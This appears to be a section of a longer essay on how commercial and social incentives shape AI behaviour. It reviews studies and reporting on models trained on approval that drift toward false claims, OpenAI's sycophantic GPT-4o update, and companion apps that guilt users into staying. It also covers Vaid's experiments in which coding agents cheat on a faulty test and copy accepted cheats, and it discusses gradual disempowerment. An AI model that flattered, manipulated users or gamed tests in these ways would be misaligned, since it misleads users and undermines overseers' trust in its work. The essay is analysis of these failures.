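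In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train a language model to please a market. They gave two small open models, Qwen and Llama, three tasks: writing sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, the model wrote two pitches. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 customers with different backgrounds and chose a pitch for each. El and Zou trained the model that wrote the pitches on the one most customers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They simulated voters and social media users the same way.

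Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. A 50 percent win rate would mean that training had not made the messages more popular.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
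| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripled. In one example, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. In another, it advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material. El and Zou had explicitly instructed the models to stay truthful.

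El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience consistently erodes alignment, but their results are mixed. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false. In sales, misleading pitches increased by three or four in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with customers and voters described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misleading pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but false claims in the election task did not change on average.

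A simulated audience can show that training on approval is risky when the people approving can't check the facts. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't discover that the case wasn't silicone and return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have other sources of information and may punish a fabrication. When they showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, the trained version was preferred in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), almost exactly the share the simulation had predicted. The simulation therefore predicted well which pitch people would like, but nobody measured whether they would still like it after receiving the product.

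The experiment also can't show that any company trains its models this way. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material through the company's own service, the system rejected the job. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained a model partly on its users' approval and released it to hundreds of millions of people. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday,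 which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks its April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

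Each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they could still do harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users would give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. The company then makes two changes, each of which adds the users' scores with a weight of 0.3. With either change alone, the honest answer still wins 9.5 to 8.7, so a team that tested them separately would find nothing wrong. With both, the flattering answer wins 11.4 to 11.

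Users' approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. This was an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on randomly chosen people. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It later called this "the wrong call". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that people who tried this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team in charge of the chatbot's tone had objected to it.

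Training can shape a model in much finer detail than A/B testing can. Choosing the best of five candidates in an A/B test gives at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about what users want, and training can draw on far more. *The Wall Street Journal*, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these signals improved little on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning.

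In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the flattery was a failure of direct alignment, because OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. The invented messaging company set its timer to five, but nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to flatter people. The model learned to do so through training on a reward that happened to favor flattery, so both OpenAI's choice of reward and the model's learning were necessary for the behavior to arise.

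OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once. Repeating the training without the thumbs-up data would show how much the ratings contributed. Thumbs-up ratings also don't measure revenue, and a company with no interest in profit might use them because they are cheap to collect and often informative. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a proxy can distort a model, but weaker evidence that the desire for revenue caused the distortion.

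Public ridicule ended the worst of the flattery within days, but a milder form lasted longer. OpenAI restored a version from late March, one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding, and did not replace GPT-4o as the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and three of those people died. With 800 million weekly users, some people would have had crises while using any chatbot, so the cases can't show how many crises the flattery caused.

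### What chatbot companies count

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial in a company that had mainly cared whether its research impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. That August, OpenAI released GPT-5 as the default model. It was less validating and better at recognizing distress, and some users complained that it was cold.

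In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year, similar to Instagram's milestones for minutes of use. The announcement is better evidence of commercial pressure than the April update because Turley gave competition as the reason, but it doesn't show that OpenAI made the model more flattering to reach the goal.

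OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company pays attention to whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". In July, Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users, a number the company had aimed to reach by the end of 2025. But OpenAI also announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from people who found its successor cold, Fortune (2026) reported. Only about 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users still chose the old model each day, so losing them would have barely reduced the total number of users.

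Return visits to a chatbot are weak evidence that it benefits people. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 439 people twice, reports that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so neither result shows that chatbots caused the harm. Experiments provide some evidence that they can. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) cites one in which prolonged exposure to flattering AI left people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions and less inclined to ask friends and family for advice.

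Users' ratings may become less trustworthy the longer people use a chatbot. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that alignment methods usually treat people's preferences as fixed and unaffected by the AI. But talking to a chatbot every day can change what people enjoy and whom they turn to. Someone who has grown used to constant praise may give a thumbs-down to an answer they would once have welcomed. Kirk and colleagues want alignment researchers to study the relationship over time, including conflicts between what a user wants now and what is good for them later.

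### Companions that resist goodbyes

The makers of companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, have an even more direct reason to keep people talking, since most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes to popular companion apps. In 37 percent of cases, the app tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment did not explain the effect.

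The same replies made people more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. A company that counted only the messages after a goodbye would miss this effect, as would the company in Kleinberg's model that kept the version with the longest sessions. Most conversations end without a goodbye. Real users said goodbye in 12 percent of conversations on one chatbot and 23 percent on another. If the audited apps were similar, these replies would appear in roughly 4 to 9 percent of their conversations, though users who talk for longer say goodbye more often.

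The audit recorded what the chatbots wrote but couldn't establish why. The company may have asked for replies that discourage users from leaving, a model trained on engagement may have learned to write them, or the model may have picked them up from romantic fiction, with no commercial cause. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that companies that make money from engagement have an incentive to use such features, which is true but doesn't show which explanation is correct. De Freitas and colleagues included one app run by a public benefit corporation, Flourish, as a contrast, but a single app differs from its rivals in too many ways to isolate the effect of its business model. A better test would train the same model twice, once to maximize time spent and once to maximize users' satisfaction a month later, and compare how the two versions respond when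 users say goodbye.

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that said they needed their users or kept asking for reassurance. One user received unprompted messages and suspected that the platform was partly trying to nudge people into chatting. But the user also came to see the messages from the companion's point of view, as if its whole sense of time depended on their conversations. A timer could send the same messages. They resemble the reminder from the invented messaging app, except that they seem to come from someone who misses the user.

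### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some striking recent evidence about how AI systems go wrong in groups has little to do with commerce. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for checking the code was faulty. Correct code failed it, and agents could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the faulty test.

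Agents from one OpenAI model cheated 7 percent of the time when they worked alone. When they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat copied it. A warning from an honest teammate reduced copying much more, unless the system had already accepted the cheat. The models differed widely, and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

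These are group effects. No agent had a customer, a rival or a share of any profit, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents' parameters never changed, so nothing rewarded them for cheating the way training rewarded El and Zou's models. An agent that saw the accepted cheat had evidence that the group tolerated cheating, as well as a method that worked. The experiments support Critch's idea, developed for companies, that studying each member separately can miss how a group will behave.

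Vaid gave some agents working alone something close to an incentive by telling them that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of these 68 agents, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that worked in teams, had an empty record and were not told this. The result resembles the behavior Kerr described, in which agents find out what is rewarded and do it. To test commercial pressure, Vaid could tell half of the agents that a client will give the contract to a competitor if the tests fail, and keep everything else the same.

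### Institutions that no longer need people

Incentives act on AI models, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI will in turn change the incentives of institutions. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. That need gives institutions a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content even when nobody is steering.

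Suppose a government gets back 1.5 in taxes for every 1 it spends on schools, because educated people earn more. It will pay for schools even if it doesn't care about children. If AI systems do most of the work and the return falls to 0.2, only voters can keep the schools open. Kulveit and colleagues expect voters' influence to shrink too, because companies that have replaced their workers will use their wealth to influence politics and culture. Where an institution already rewards something bad for people, AI systems may also pursue it more effectively than human staff did. People could end up with no influence over how the world's resources are used, or even unable to meet their basic needs.

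The argument weakens one of the main reasons for leaving institutions out of alignment research, that institutions must act through people and so can't go far against them. A company that replaced its staff with AI would no longer have to worry about engineers resigning. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions is not enough.

Critics reply that shareholders and voters who don't want to lose their power could ask aligned AI which decisions would take it away, and it would answer honestly. Each would have a selfish reason to listen, so they wouldn't need to coordinate. Defenders respond by imagining two competing groups. One asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. The first group wins, but its people are no longer in charge. The critics see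 no reason why only one group should survive. They also point out that an AI that truly represents its owner can decide as fast as any other, so owners could let it make the decisions without giving up control of the profits.

I think the critics have the stronger argument about owners, for much the same reason that Christiano had the stronger argument in his debate with Critch about extinction. People who own nothing are in a weaker position. An honest adviser can tell a worker with no savings that their influence is disappearing, but the worker may be unable to stop it.

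Another reply is that the final failure would be an ordinary alignment failure. Institutions have often served people poorly, yet people have still benefited from them. Removing the last humans from decisions would be new, but by then powerful AI systems would have to be acting against human interests or resisting correction, and alignment researchers already study both. This reply is convincing for the worst outcomes, in which people can't meet their basic needs. It is less convincing for a world in which every AI system faithfully serves somebody but most people have no system serving them. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, that would be a failure of social alignment without a failure of direct alignment.

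All of this is still a prediction, and no experiment like Vaid's supports it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held so far, but whether institutions will stop serving people they no longer need is a separate question with few close precedents.

### Developers' incentives and platforms' incentives

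This evidence might suggest that alignment researchers should study the incentives of AI developers, or that they should also study platforms that use no AI. It supports the first conclusion well. OpenAI's choice of reward signals and its trust in A/B tests changed how a widely used model behaved. Staff noticed the change before launch, but the company released the model anyway. A researcher who examined only the finished model would have found the flattery without learning why OpenAI had released it. OpenAI later promised to change its launch process by treating problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. Outsiders could check whether the company keeps that promise when it is losing users.

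Researchers can study AI developers directly, so the case for studying platforms without AI needs a further argument. OpenAI had hired many people from companies that try to maximize screen time, and anyone familiar with engagement targets could have predicted trouble, but AI researchers had predicted it too. One described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had a test for flattery in 2022, three years before the update. OpenAI's launch process lacked such a test, and research on message forwarding would not have provided one.

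*Gradual Disempowerment* also leaves this gap open. It gives researchers a reason to study companies and governments that are replacing people with AI, but a messaging app with a badly chosen forwarding limit isn't replacing people with AI.

Research on platforms could still prove useful if it produced a method that AI developers lack. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A messaging company could test a way to do this. It would choose how many reminders to send one group based on what users say about the app three months later, choose the number for another group to maximize opens, and check whether the first group is better off. An AI developer might then borrow the survey, but it would learn more about chatbots by running the same comparison on two versions of its own.
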